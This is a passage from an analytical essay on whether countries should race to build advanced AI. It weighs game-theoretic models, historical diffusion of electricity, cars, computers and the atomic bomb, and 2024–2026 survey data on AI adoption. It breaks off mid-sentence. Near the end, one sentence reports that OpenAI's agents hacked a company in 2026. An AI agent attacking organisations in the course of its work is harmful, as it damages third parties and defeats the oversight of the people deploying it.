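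Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, include the size of each country's lead and assume that racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the countries are level, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

| How bad loss of control is, compared with how good a safe win is | What each country should do |
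|---|---|
| Less than about 1.6 times | Race |
| Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times | Hold back if the other does |
| More than about 8.9 times | Hold back whatever the other does |

If winning brings only 70% of that advantage, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A less decisive AI therefore makes restraint easier, as Alexander would expect.

Abraham and colleagues' basic model has no equivalent of the bottom row. In their model, one racing country creates the whole danger, so its rival may as well race too. Roussel and colleagues make the danger depend on how careful the winner was, so a second racing country adds to it. Their assumption seems more realistic if a catastrophe would come from the first superintelligence. Abraham and colleagues' assumption fits better if one reckless project is enough to endanger everybody, whoever finishes first.

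None of this describes what governments are doing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, points out that people can race when it is not in their interest. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The other cities' efforts are a poor reason for any city to want the biggest horse.

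### An example with invented numbers

A government that is unsure has to estimate how likely decisive AI is to be hard to align. The following numbers are invented, only to illustrate how that estimate affects the decision. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI will be decisive. If it is also hard to align, a delay for safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe, a loss of 100, by 10 percentage points. If it is decisive and safe, the delay raises the chance of losing the lead, a loss of 50, by 30 percentage points.

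| | 80% of decisive cases are hard to align | 20% of decisive cases are hard to align |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI is decisive and hard to align | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Chance that AI is decisive and safe | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Expected gain from delay | 0.16 × 0.1 × 100 = 1.6 | 0.04 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.4 |
| Expected cost of delay | 0.04 × 0.3 × 50 = 0.6 | 0.16 × 0.3 × 50 = 2.4 |

Delay is the better choice on the left and the worse one on the right. The two choices are equally good when 60% of decisive cases are hard to align. Alexander in effect puts the share near 100%, while someone who holds the safe-and-decisive view puts it near zero. They could agree on how likely AI is to be decisive and still give opposite advice about delay.

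The example leaves out the other 80% of cases, in which AI is not decisive. If delay also caused a loss of more than 1.25 in each of those, through later medicines or slower growth, it would not be worthwhile even on the left. The example also assumes that the delay works. If a less careful rival took the lead, the chance of catastrophe might fall by only 0.03, and the gain on the left would be 0.48, less than the loss of 0.6. A delay that the rival joins is much better, because it protects the lead as well as reducing the danger.

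### Would it matter who won?

The loss of 50 in the example depends on how much worse the world would be if the wrong country won. Alexander thinks the difference would be small after a technological singularity, in which AI packs thousands of years of progress into a few years. In his view, Xi Jinping imprisoned Uighurs because he feared a revolt, and he would have no reason to keep doing so if he controlled technology that made revolt impossible. There would also be so much wealth that dividing it would no longer seem urgent. Alexander thinks only a sadist or an extreme ideologue would spoil such a future, and he does not think people like that are close to building advanced AI.

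If he is right, the loss might be 5 instead of 50. Delaying would then lose only 0.24 in the right-hand column, less than the 0.4 it gains, so a government should delay even if most decisive AI would be safe.

But a ruler who has no reason to fear a revolt also doesn't need to please anybody. Many rulers have persecuted people out of conviction, and more wealth would not have changed their minds. Alexander admits that some questions would remain, such as who may have children, and says he would accept the answers of China's National People's Congress, the US constitution or Meta's corporate charter. Many people would not, especially if they could never change the answer. A ruler would also take time to become secure. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* thought that most people in charge of superintelligence would produce a very good future in the long term, but that their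 political enemies might fare worst in the short term.

The most serious objection is that whoever controls the transition could make their values and their power permanent. Past dictatorships ended when the dictator died, lost a war or lost the loyalty of his soldiers, and a ruler with aligned superintelligence might avoid all three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that reckless development could lock in values and leave the world permanently worse than it might have been, which the philosopher William MacAskill calls a "mistopia". Rendall and colleagues think Aschenbrenner's fear of lasting totalitarian rule is reasonable, but add that an American monopoly could also produce a dictator in the United States.

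Alexander can accept much of this. His final claim is only that the choice between such rulers isn't important enough to justify a lower chance of human survival. If permanent rule by the wrong country is as bad as a catastrophe, a loss of 100, then delay gains 1.6 and loses 1.2 in the left-hand column, but gains 0.4 and loses 4.8 in the right-hand column. Someone who fears permanent tyranny that much should still delay if at least three quarters of decisive AI would be hard to align.

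## What past technologies did to the balance of power

Alexander starts from the historical claim that a lead in an ordinary technology soon fades and leaves the balance of power unchanged. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races* he points out that all developed countries now have electricity, cars and computers. That is nearly true by definition, since a country without electricity wouldn't be called developed. It also describes the outcome after a century or so, while governments mostly worry about the decades before that.

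### Electricity

No country was clearly first with electricity. Michael Faraday generated a current from magnetism in London in 1831, Werner Siemens built an early practical dynamo in Berlin in the 1860s, and a power station at Holborn Viaduct in London was supplying lamps several months before Edison opened his in New York.

Factories in the leading industrial countries then switched to electric motors at a similar pace. According to *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021), the share of manufacturing horsepower that came from electric motors rose from just under 5% in 1899 to 55% in 1919 in the United States, and from 20% in 1907 to 76% in 1933 in Germany. Germany was only a few years behind, although its factories gained less productivity from the change. Britain was slower, despite its early start. The historian Thomas Hughes counted about 70 generating stations in London just before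 the First World War, using ten different frequencies between them, and Britain had no national grid until the 1930s.

The balance of economic power shifted while electricity was spreading. According to the economic historian Paul Bairoch, America's share of world manufacturing rose from 15% in 1880 to 32% in 1913, while Britain's fell from 23% to 14%. Electricity cannot have caused much of this, because in 1899 it still drove less than a twentieth of American factory machinery. It more plausibly contributed to America's growing share in the 1920s, when factories gave each machine its own motor and productivity jumped. That share reached 39% in 1928, though the First World War had also damaged America's European rivals. Alexander's claim that electricity did not especially advantage America is too strong for the 1920s, but he is right that other industrial countries could and did copy the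 technology.

### Cars

Germany invented the car but did not dominate the industry. Karl Benz patented his car there in 1886, and France was the largest producer at the turn of the century. American firms then learned to make cars cheaply in large numbers, and by the 1920s the United States was building more than four fifths of the world's motor vehicles. It led for about 75 years, until Japan overtook it in 1980. China became the largest producer in 2009.

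The lead mattered a great deal during the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making tanks, aircraft engines and bombers. The United States also sent the Soviet Union some 400,000 trucks and jeeps, which helped the Red Army supply its advance across eastern Europe, while the German army still relied on hundreds of thousands of horses. America had more people, steel and oil than Germany, so it would have been formidable even without its lead in cars. But Alexander's exception for "a badly timed war" includes this one, the largest in history.

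Alexander also says that American car policy has nothing to do with a military race against China. That was fair in 2023, but in January 2025 the US government banned Chinese software and some Chinese hardware from internet-connected cars on national security grounds. It was concerned that the computers now built into cars could be used for spying and sabotage.

### Computers

Several countries built early computers within a few years of each other. Konrad Zuse finished a programmable calculating machine in Berlin in 1941, British codebreakers were running Colossus by early 1944, and American engineers completed ENIAC in 1945. A British catering company, J. Lyons, began using a computer for its business accounts in 1951. But American firms, above all IBM, dominated the industry within about a decade.

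The Soviet Union is the best test of Alexander's suggestion that a country which falls behind can "just steal the tech and catch up". In the late 1960s Soviet leaders decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of computers that had gone on sale in 1965. The first copies appeared in the early 1970s, after IBM had announced the System/360's successor. Copying kept the Soviets years behind, and the gap grew as American chips improved. In 1984 the chief of the Soviet general staff, Nikolai Ogarkov, warned publicly that new conventional weapons with electronic guidance were becoming almost as destructive as nuclear ones. The Soviet Union collapsed for many reasons, and its nuclear weapons deterred an attack to the end. But after twenty years of Soviet copying, the American lead in computing was helping to shift the military balance.

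America's allies did much better than the Soviet Union at making chips. Japan became a leading maker of memory chips in the 1980s, and Taiwan now makes most of the world's most advanced processors. Both could buy American equipment, train their engineers at American universities and sell to American customers. The Soviet Union had good mathematicians but could do little of this.

### Britain's century

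The hardest case for Alexander is one that he does not discuss. Steam engines and spinning machines posed no alignment problem, yet the first country to industrialise stayed ahead for most of a century. Bairoch estimated shares of world manufacturing output as follows, in per cent:

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1830 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.9 | 4.3 | 9.5 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 | 13.6 |
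| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 | 32.0 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 29.8 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| India | 24.5 | 19.7 | 17.6 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The early figures are rough, but the changes are far larger than any likely error. Britain's share rose twelvefold in 130 years. The United States overtook Britain between 1880 and 1900, and Germany did so between 1900 and 1913. Britain looks less dominant in the economist Angus Maddison's estimates of total output, which include farming. By that measure, it had about 5% of the world economy in 1820, 9% in 1870 and 8% in 1913. But it had only about one fortieth of the world's people in 1870, so its output per person was more than three times the world average.

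Britain kept this lead for so long even though it failed to keep its technology secret. Parliament banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843, but neither measure worked well. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English cotton mill, sailed for America in 1789 having memorized the design of the machines, and had a mill running in Rhode Island within two years. Britain's share of world manufacturing kept rising for another ninety years after that. Other countries could easily copy a single mill, but they took much longer to build up the mechanics, coal mines, canals, banks and customers that made thousands of mills profitable.

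Britain's industrial lead did not let it dominate the other great powers. It fought Russia in the Crimea with France as an ally, and it could not stop Prussia from defeating Austria and France and uniting Germany. It had the world's strongest navy but a small army, and its rivals could buy British machines, often with British loans. Britain had a lasting lead but nothing close to what the AI debate calls a decisive strategic advantage over these powers.

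Countries that did not industrialise fared far worse. In 1839 Britain went to war with China, partly to protect its opium trade, and iron steamships carried its guns up rivers where sailing ships struggled. China had to give up Hong Kong and open five ports. In India, cheap machine-made cloth ruined many spinners and weavers. China's and India's shares of world manufacturing fell partly because other countries' output grew, but Bairoch found that manufacturing per person also fell by more than half in both countries.

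Britain's political power was also a cause. The East India Company had conquered Bengal by the 1760s, before factories or steamships could have helped, and colonial rulers later prevented India from protecting its industries with tariffs. Britain's machines and its political power strengthened each other. People who hold the safe-and-decisive view fear that combination in a rival, and none of Alexander's three examples includes it.

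### The country that spreads a technology

Slater's mill raises the question of why some countries get so much more out of a technology than others that also have it. Jeffrey Ding tries to answer it in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). His doctoral thesis on the same subject, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), argues that a country gains more by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy than by dominating innovation in a few fast-growing new industries and collecting monopoly profits from them. Most earlier scholars thought countries rose in the second way, a view called *leading-sector* theory. Spreading a technology through an economy takes decades and, above all, requires many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to each trade.

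He compares the two theories in three industrial revolutions:

| Period | Leading-sector explanation | Ding's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution | Profits from cotton textiles | Iron machinery spread through many trades, helped by a large supply of trained mechanics |
| America's rise in the second | Mastery of new industries such as chemicals and electrical goods | Machine tools and interchangeable parts spread across manufacturing |
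| Japan's failure to overtake America in the third | Japan should have won through consumer electronics and semiconductors | American businesses put computers to wider use |

Britain's rise does little to separate the theories, since Britain was strong both in the new industries and in spreading their methods. The other two cases are more useful. Germany had the star chemists, but America, which was better at applying basic chemical processes across many industries, became the productivity leader. Japan is the clearest test. In the 1980s, American officials feared that Japan's strength in electronics would make it the leading economic power (Wellisz 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*). Japan led several of the industries that were supposed to matter, but it did not overtake the United States.

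Ding also tests his theory's claims about skills on a larger group of countries by comparing their training of software engineers with their use of computers. The result fits his theory, but it is hard to tell which causes which, because firms that use many computers also create demand for software engineers. Ding does not claim to explain national power completely. He told a podcast from the think tank ECIPE (2025) that he was asking the narrower question of how technology drove Britain's rise, if it did.

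If Ding is right, the country that invents a technology won't necessarily be the one that gains the most power from it. Alexander would be wrong to expect ordinary technologies not to change the balance of power, but people who want to reach powerful AI first would also be pursuing the wrong goal. Ding thinks American officials worry too much about advanced inventions leaking to China. He would rather they trained more engineers and stopped turning away Chinese students, who add to America's supply of engineers.

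*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains criticisms of the book that the journal Asia Policy invited from other scholars. The critics mostly accept that historians have paid too much attention to invention. Daniel Drezner objects that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can be sure which technology will prove to be general-purpose. He adds that if shifts in power begin decades before they become visible, few politicians will have any reason to act in time. Ding replies that researchers can measure early signs, such as how many kinds of patent mention a technology, and that it is not his job to make his findings politically convenient.

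David Kang argues more simply that Japan had too few people to match America. Ding replies that Japan came close enough to be a real challenger, since in the early 1990s its output per person reached about 85% of America's and its total output 71%. They partly disagree about how to measure power. If a country had four times America's population and a quarter of its output per person, the two economies would be the same size, and Kang would say the country had caught up. Ding prefers measures that combine total output with output per person, because a poor country has to spend more of its income on feeding and policing its people. Multiplying the two figures would give that country only a quarter of America's power. Japan's smaller population explains why its economy was unlikely to become larger than America's, but not why its productivity stopped catching up.

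Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise the objection to Ding's theory that matters most for AI. They ask whether AI might differ from earlier technologies because it replaces workers so quickly that copying itself becomes the main way it spreads. Ding's theory depends on engineers, who take years to train. If AI could do their work, a country with few engineers but plenty of computing power might spread AI quickly, and the advantage could return to whoever had the best systems.

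### Electricity goes to war

Ding and Dafoe applied the same reasoning to armed forces and expected general-purpose technologies to widen gaps in military power. An army using such a technology throughout its operations needs engineers, suppliers and repair shops, and it can draw on these only if civilian industry already has them. Some scholars, including Drezner in earlier work, had argued that general-purpose technologies even out military power, because private companies develop them and sell them to everyone.

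Electricity's military effects were slow to arrive and hard to foresee. Popular writers in the 1880s and 1890s imagined rays that would destroy whole armies. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 devices and did much to electrify the fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". The British navy had been fitting radios to its ships since 1900. The US Navy could have started at about the same time but took some fifteen years to adopt radio fully, partly because captains did not want orders from shore. Radar, perhaps the most important military use of electricity, relied on a discovery from 1888 but became important only in the Second World War.

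Factories affected the balance of power more than any single device did. Britain entered the First World War with 154 aeroplanes, and four years later its factories, using cheap electric power, were making 30,000 a year.

Russia's example shows that a clever early use of a technology is worth little by itself. In 1904, Russian forces jammed Japanese radio signals, the first use of radio jamming in war. But at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans could intercept Russian marching orders sent by radio. The Germans captured about 100,000 men. The Russian military had spent years training specialists and buying equipment, but the country had no leading electrical companies, and the war cut off its imports.

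Russia was also poorer than Britain, which might explain the whole difference. To check, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which need a much narrower set of skills. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and some were as good as any foreign design. This evidence is useful, but the comparison is imperfect because Russia relied on Germany for the engines. Germany had one of the world's strongest electrical industries and still lost the war, so a lead in a general-purpose technology is not enough to win a war.

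Ding and Dafoe suggest that AI's full military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s if it follows electricity's timetable, starting from the early 2010s. They mention some evidence that such delays have been getting shorter. The delay would be shorter still if AI did much of the reorganising.

### Four years with the only atomic bombs

Radio and radar spread gradually, but the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for four years, from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union's in August 1949. Alexander's claim that this brief dominance was enough to win the Second World War overstates the bomb's role. The bomb helped to end the war but did not decide it, because Germany had already surrendered and Japan was under blockade and close to defeat.

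The United States gained surprisingly little power from its nuclear monopoly after the Second World War. While the monopoly lasted, communists took control of Czechoslovakia, the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin for almost a year, and Mao Zedong's armies won most of China. Stalin also rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under international control.

One reason is that America had very few bombs. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, it had two at the end of 1945, 13 in the middle of 1947 and 50 a year later. None of them was assembled, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. Only about thirty aircraft could carry them. In 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities and concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning western Europe.

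American leaders were also unwilling to use the bombs they had. A few people, including at times the philosopher Bertrand Russell, favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war before it could build its own bomb. President Truman's government did not seriously consider this. Americans wanted their soldiers home, and attacking a recent ally without provocation would have horrified most of them. No one in Washington knew how little time they had, either. American intelligence thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but spies inside the Manhattan Project had given Soviet scientists a detailed description of the American design, which the scientists copied.

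Anyone who expects a lead in AI to bring domination has to explain why these obstacles would not recur. Scarcity might not recur. America had few bombs because plutonium was hard to make, whereas a country can copy an AI system onto as many computers as it has. But the country would still need factories to turn the system's ideas into weapons, and its leaders would have to recognise their lead while it lasted and be prepared to use those weapons.

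### Who catches up, and who does not

Most of these cases concern countries that were already rivals. To see what happened in other countries too, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn published a study in 2010 that traced the spread of 15 technologies across 166 countries. They estimated that the average *adoption lag*, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, was 45 years. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

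Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, added a second measure, *intensity of use*. This is how much a country uses a technology once it has arrived, after allowing for the country's income and the date of arrival. A country with a handful of telephones in its capital and a country with one in every home have both adopted the telephone, but they differ greatly in intensity. Their data cover 25 technologies and 139 countries. These are their averages for some of the technologies, with intensity converted into a percentage of the Western level:

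| Technology | Invention | Average adoption lag | Intensity of use in the average country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanised spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

The delay between a technology's invention and its adoption has shrunk everywhere, and faster in poor countries. The trends that Comin and Mestieri estimate imply that a technology invented in 1820 reached Western countries about 42 years before the rest of the world, while one invented in 1983 reached them three to four years before. But countries outside the West used newer technologies less intensively relative to the West. Their relative intensity of use fell by about 0.5% for each year later that a technology was invented.

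This second trend is much less regular than the first. Personal computers, for example, did better than cars. Comin and Mestieri also considered whether the gap had opened in a single step around 1860, but steady widening fitted the data somewhat better.

In 1820 the average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times as high. This gap grew by a factor of 3.9. In a growth model that includes both when technologies arrived and how much they were used, it grew by a factor of about 2.9, or 75% as much. In the model, slower arrival and weaker use contributed about equally in the nineteenth century, and differences in use widened the gap in the twentieth. If those differences had stayed at their original level, the West's relative advantage in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

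The 75% is an accounting result and does not show that technology was the original cause. Comin and Mestieri do not know why intensity of use diverged. Bad government, poor schools or colonial rule could have held back the use of technology and also kept countries poor in other ways. The model does show that a technology's arrival is a bad measure of catching up, which is a problem for Alexander's remark that every developed country now has electricity and cars.

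Whether a country caught up usually depended on what it already had when the technology appeared. Germany and the United States had engineers, capital and governments that could build up an industry, and they overtook Britain within about a century. Japan later did the same in cars. China now has all of these things, so the history gives Alexander more support on whether America could keep a permanent lead over China through an ordinary technology, but almost none on whether it matters to be among the leaders. India's economy recently became larger than Britain's, but more than two hundred years after the first cotton mills, the average Indian still produces only a fraction of what the average Briton does.

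## How fast AI is spreading into use

Comin and Mestieri's distinction between when a technology arrives and how much people use it also matters for AI, even within one rich country. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) reports the first nationally representative American survey of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. It found that 39.4% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT, but that AI assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. Both sides have argued over these figures.

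Bick and colleagues then estimated that AI might have raised the country's labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. They multiplied the share of work hours in which people used AI, 0.5% to 3.5%, by 25%, the median productivity gain in five randomised studies of people doing a task. They warned that results from small studies may not hold for a whole economy.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor used the work hours to argue that people were adopting AI more slowly than popular accounts suggested. The AI Futures Project replied that hours are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. That is a fair point, but Amazon needed years to build the warehouses and delivery routes that make those minutes useful.

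### What the latest figures measure

The polling company Gallup surveys American employees on how often they use AI at work. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the results for August 2026, and Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* gives those from a year earlier. Bick and colleagues have continued their own survey. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports their figures for hours assisted by AI, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reports those for time saved. *The state of AI in 2026*, by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), reports a survey for the consulting firm McKinsey of 1,719 people about AI in their organisations, including its effect on operating profit.

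| | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| *Availability:* employees who say their organisation has introduced AI | – | 49% (August 2026) |
| *Occasional use:* employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 45% (August 2025) | 53% (August 2026) |
| *Daily use:* employees who use AI at work every day | 10% (August 2025) | 16% (August 2026) |
| *Intensity:* work hours that AI assists | 4.1% (late 2024) | 6.3% (spring 2026) |
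| *Time saved:* as a share of all work hours | 1.4% (late 2024) | 2.2% (spring 2026) |
| *Profit:* respondents who see any effect on operating profit | about 37% (2025) | 37% (2026) |

People can cite the first two rows to argue that AI is everywhere, or the last to argue that it has changed little. The jump from 0.5–3.5% of work hours in August 2024 to 4.1% a few months later is not evidence of rapid growth, because the later series gives the midpoint between a lower and an upper bound, as FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* explains. Bick's team has also revised its best-known figure, the share of adults using AI in August 2024, from 39% to 45%. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) gives the revised figure and puts the share at 62% in May 2026.

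The team calls adoption widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who perform them. People who have used AI for six months or longer use it for more of their tasks, so use per person could keep rising even if the number of users stopped growing.

Time saved has risen by about half a percentage point a year. If people used all of it productively, it would add about that much to annual productivity growth, which is valuable but far below the 5% a year that American factories achieved in the 1920s. However, these are workers' own estimates, and the highest answer they can choose is "more than 4 additional hours", so a programmer whose AI agents did a week's work overnight counts the same as someone who saved five hours.

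Business surveys are even harder to compare. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the US Census Bureau's latest figures, which show that 25.0% of American establishments use AI, as do more than 60% of those in computing and publishing. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives 3.7% for September 2023 and about 10% for late 2025. But in November 2025 the Bureau stopped asking only about AI in producing goods or services and began asking about any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. That change accounts for about 8 points of the apparent 21-point rise since 2023. Since October 2026 the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence" because of Trump's order on the term, as *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports.

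FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product in September, about twice the Census figure. The Census asks about use in the past two weeks, and a business can pay for a subscription that nobody has used in that time, which may partly explain the gap.

Effects on whole companies are much harder to find than effects on individuals. In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, 80% of people said AI had made them more productive, yet the share seeing any effect on profit has not risen in a year. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next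 three years. Such expectations have been too high before. Some people in McKinsey's 2025 survey expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce, but only about half as many reported a year later that it had.

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that AI has had only a small effect on productivity across the American economy so far. Productivity growth has picked up, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. Building AI has had a more visible effect than using it. Lichtenberg reports that annual American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, an increase equal to 2.1% of the economy.

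As the J-curve implies, these flat results are hard to interpret, so a better sign is whether firms are reorganising. In organisations that have introduced AI, 65% of employees told Gallup that it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most see no change in how they collaborate. This looks like the group-drive stage of electrification, when factory owners bought motors but kept the old shafts.

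Tinkoff and colleagues found that organisations gaining the most from AI, reported by about 6% of respondents, tended to have redesigned their work around it. This fits Paul David's history, though well-run companies might both redesign their work and make more money for other reasons. McKinsey also has an interest in the finding, because it sells advice on redesigning work.

### Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies?

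Bick and colleagues measured each technology's adoption from the release of its first mass-market product. After two years, 39.5% of American adults used generative AI, compared with 20% for the internet. Personal computers had reached 20% after three years. At work, though, people adopted AI about as fast as they had personal computers. AI's faster overall adoption came from use at home, probably because computers in the 1980s were expensive and hard to carry around.

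AI appears to be spreading much faster than electricity did, although the figures for each measure different things. In 1899, 17 years after Edison opened his power station, electric motors supplied just under 5% of the horsepower in American factories. Less than four years after ChatGPT appeared, AI was assisting 6.3% of work hours. An electric motor supplied all the power for the machines it drove, while people still do most of the work in an hour that AI assists. Workers estimate that an hour with AI's help produces about as much as an hour and twenty minutes without it.

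All these comparisons depend on the start date chosen for each technology. Bick and colleagues chose the IBM PC of 1981, but people had been buying personal computers since the 1970s, and OpenAI sold access to earlier language models before it released ChatGPT. Price also affects how fast a technology spreads. A family in 1981 had to buy a computer, while most people could try ChatGPT for free on a device they already owned. AI has therefore spread quickly partly because computers, phones and the internet were already widespread.

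Narayanan and Kapoor argue that comparing the spread of AI with that of the personal computer leaves out differences in price and in how many hours people spent using each technology. They conclude that AI may have spread much more slowly, depending on the measure.

AI also changes while people are adopting it. Chatbots in 2022 answered questions, while agents in 2026 can carry out long tasks. An adoption curve that counts users of both combines different products, so it is weak evidence of how fast a much more capable system would spread. Such a system might require less reorganisation because it could adapt to existing work, or more because managers would have to decide how far to trust it.

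### The most aggressive adopters

The AI Futures Project thinks the most aggressive adopters determine how fast AI spreads, so averages are misleading. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples of slow adoption came mostly from institutions such as hospitals and courts. A hospital that buys a tool to predict sepsis has to hold meetings, sign a contract, connect the tool to its records and train its staff, while a doctor can ask a chatbot for a second opinion without any of those steps. The project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, although hospitals still had no good AI tool for sepsis.

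Bick's team has evidence for both sides. Some workers use AI far more than researchers had predicted from their tasks, particularly when they can decide how to do their work. For example, 71% of special education teachers and 49% of laundry workers use AI, each roughly double the prediction. But only 17% of medical secretaries use it, against a prediction of 61%, and doctors use it less than predicted when prescribing treatments. Bick's team points to privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes as reasons for the lower use.

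Employers also seem to influence whether workers use AI. In the 2024 survey, 83% of workers whose employers encouraged AI used it, compared with 7% of those who reported no encouragement. Employers may be encouraging AI mainly where it is useful anyway, but the gap is very large. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) also links differences in adoption between America and Europe to how firms manage people.

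The AI Futures Project thinks adoption matters most among AI companies, governments and armed forces. Its evidence is strongest for AI companies. In Bick's survey, computer and information research scientists have the highest rate of AI use of any occupation, at 87%. Gallup finds that 44% of employees in technology use AI daily, compared with 8% to 17% in most other industries. The people closest to AI development have therefore adopted AI much faster than the average suggests, which matters a great deal if their use speeds up AI progress.

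The evidence on governments is more mixed. The project cites a 2025 survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. Because four popular models recommended a similar formula, it also suspects that Trump's staff used a chatbot to set his tariffs in April 2025. The government denied this. If the suspicion is right, a few minutes with a chatbot affected world trade while adding almost nothing to the count of assisted work hours. But the formula affected trade only because a president had the power to impose tariffs and used it.

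For armed forces, the project cites $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025. The contracts show that the department wanted AI, but not that its officers had learned to use it in combat. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their forecast, so they have no direct answer to this evidence.

Their general reply is that AI's effects still depend on institutions changing, however eager some users are. This is a good reply where other people's consent is necessary, as in drug trials. It is weaker where slow adopters have to compete with fast ones, as rival firms and armies do. It is weakest for harm, because AI can harm organizations whether or not they have adopted it, as when OpenAI's agents hacked a company in 2026.

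### What the two camps agreed on

In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find hardly any. That November they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, who had brought the group together, wrote the first draft.

Narayanan, Kapoor and three members of the AI Futures Project agreed that AI will be a normal technology until *strong AGI* exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade. By strong AGI they meant AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, and can do nearly everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. The three AI Futures Project members gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival. Narayanan and Kapoor did not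 expect it soon, because they think developing it would require slow feedback from the real world. They accepted that if it did arrive within ten years, their view would have failed or would no longer be useful.

Slow adoption up to 2026 doesn't support one camp over the other, because both expected industries to hand over tasks gradually until strong AGI arrives. They disagree about what happens then. The AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive adopters will matter most as strong AGI approaches.

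The two sides also agreed that alignment is unsolved, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep it away from critical systems. They still disagreed about how far other controls can make up for poor alignment. Both wanted independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. Both thought a rapid improvement in AI would be dangerous if a company kept it secret, though only one camp expects an intelligence explosion.

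A year later, their shared predictions have had mixed success:

| Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | On course: Carollo and colleagues find steady and perhaps accelerating improvement |
| AI will spread through the economy gradually, and people will still do most jobs in early 2029 | Holding so far: 96% of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had not changed their employment |
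| AI may still fail at simple errands, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029 | Too early to judge, and too cautious to be a strong test |
| Before strong AGI, AI will mostly be a tool that cannot work alone for long | Doing badly: agents complete longer and longer software tasks |
| In early 2029 AI will still be unable to discover new science independently | Doing badly: AI has already contributed to solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow |

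The two predictions that are doing badly both underestimated what AI could do, although a defender of the last one could say that mathematics is not science, or that people chose the problem. The forecast of gradual adoption has held up. It assumed that AI would remain a tool and that people would move to other tasks as AI took over old ones. The first assumption is now less secure, so gradual adoption up to 2026 is a weaker guide to the years before 2029 than it seemed when the statement was signed.

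## Could AI progress widen a small lead?

When an economy adopts AI slowly, its rivals have years in which to copy it. The same delay would matter much more if AI made the leading economy grow much faster. Suppose two countries follow the same path of growth, but one is some time behind the other. The leader's advantage is then:

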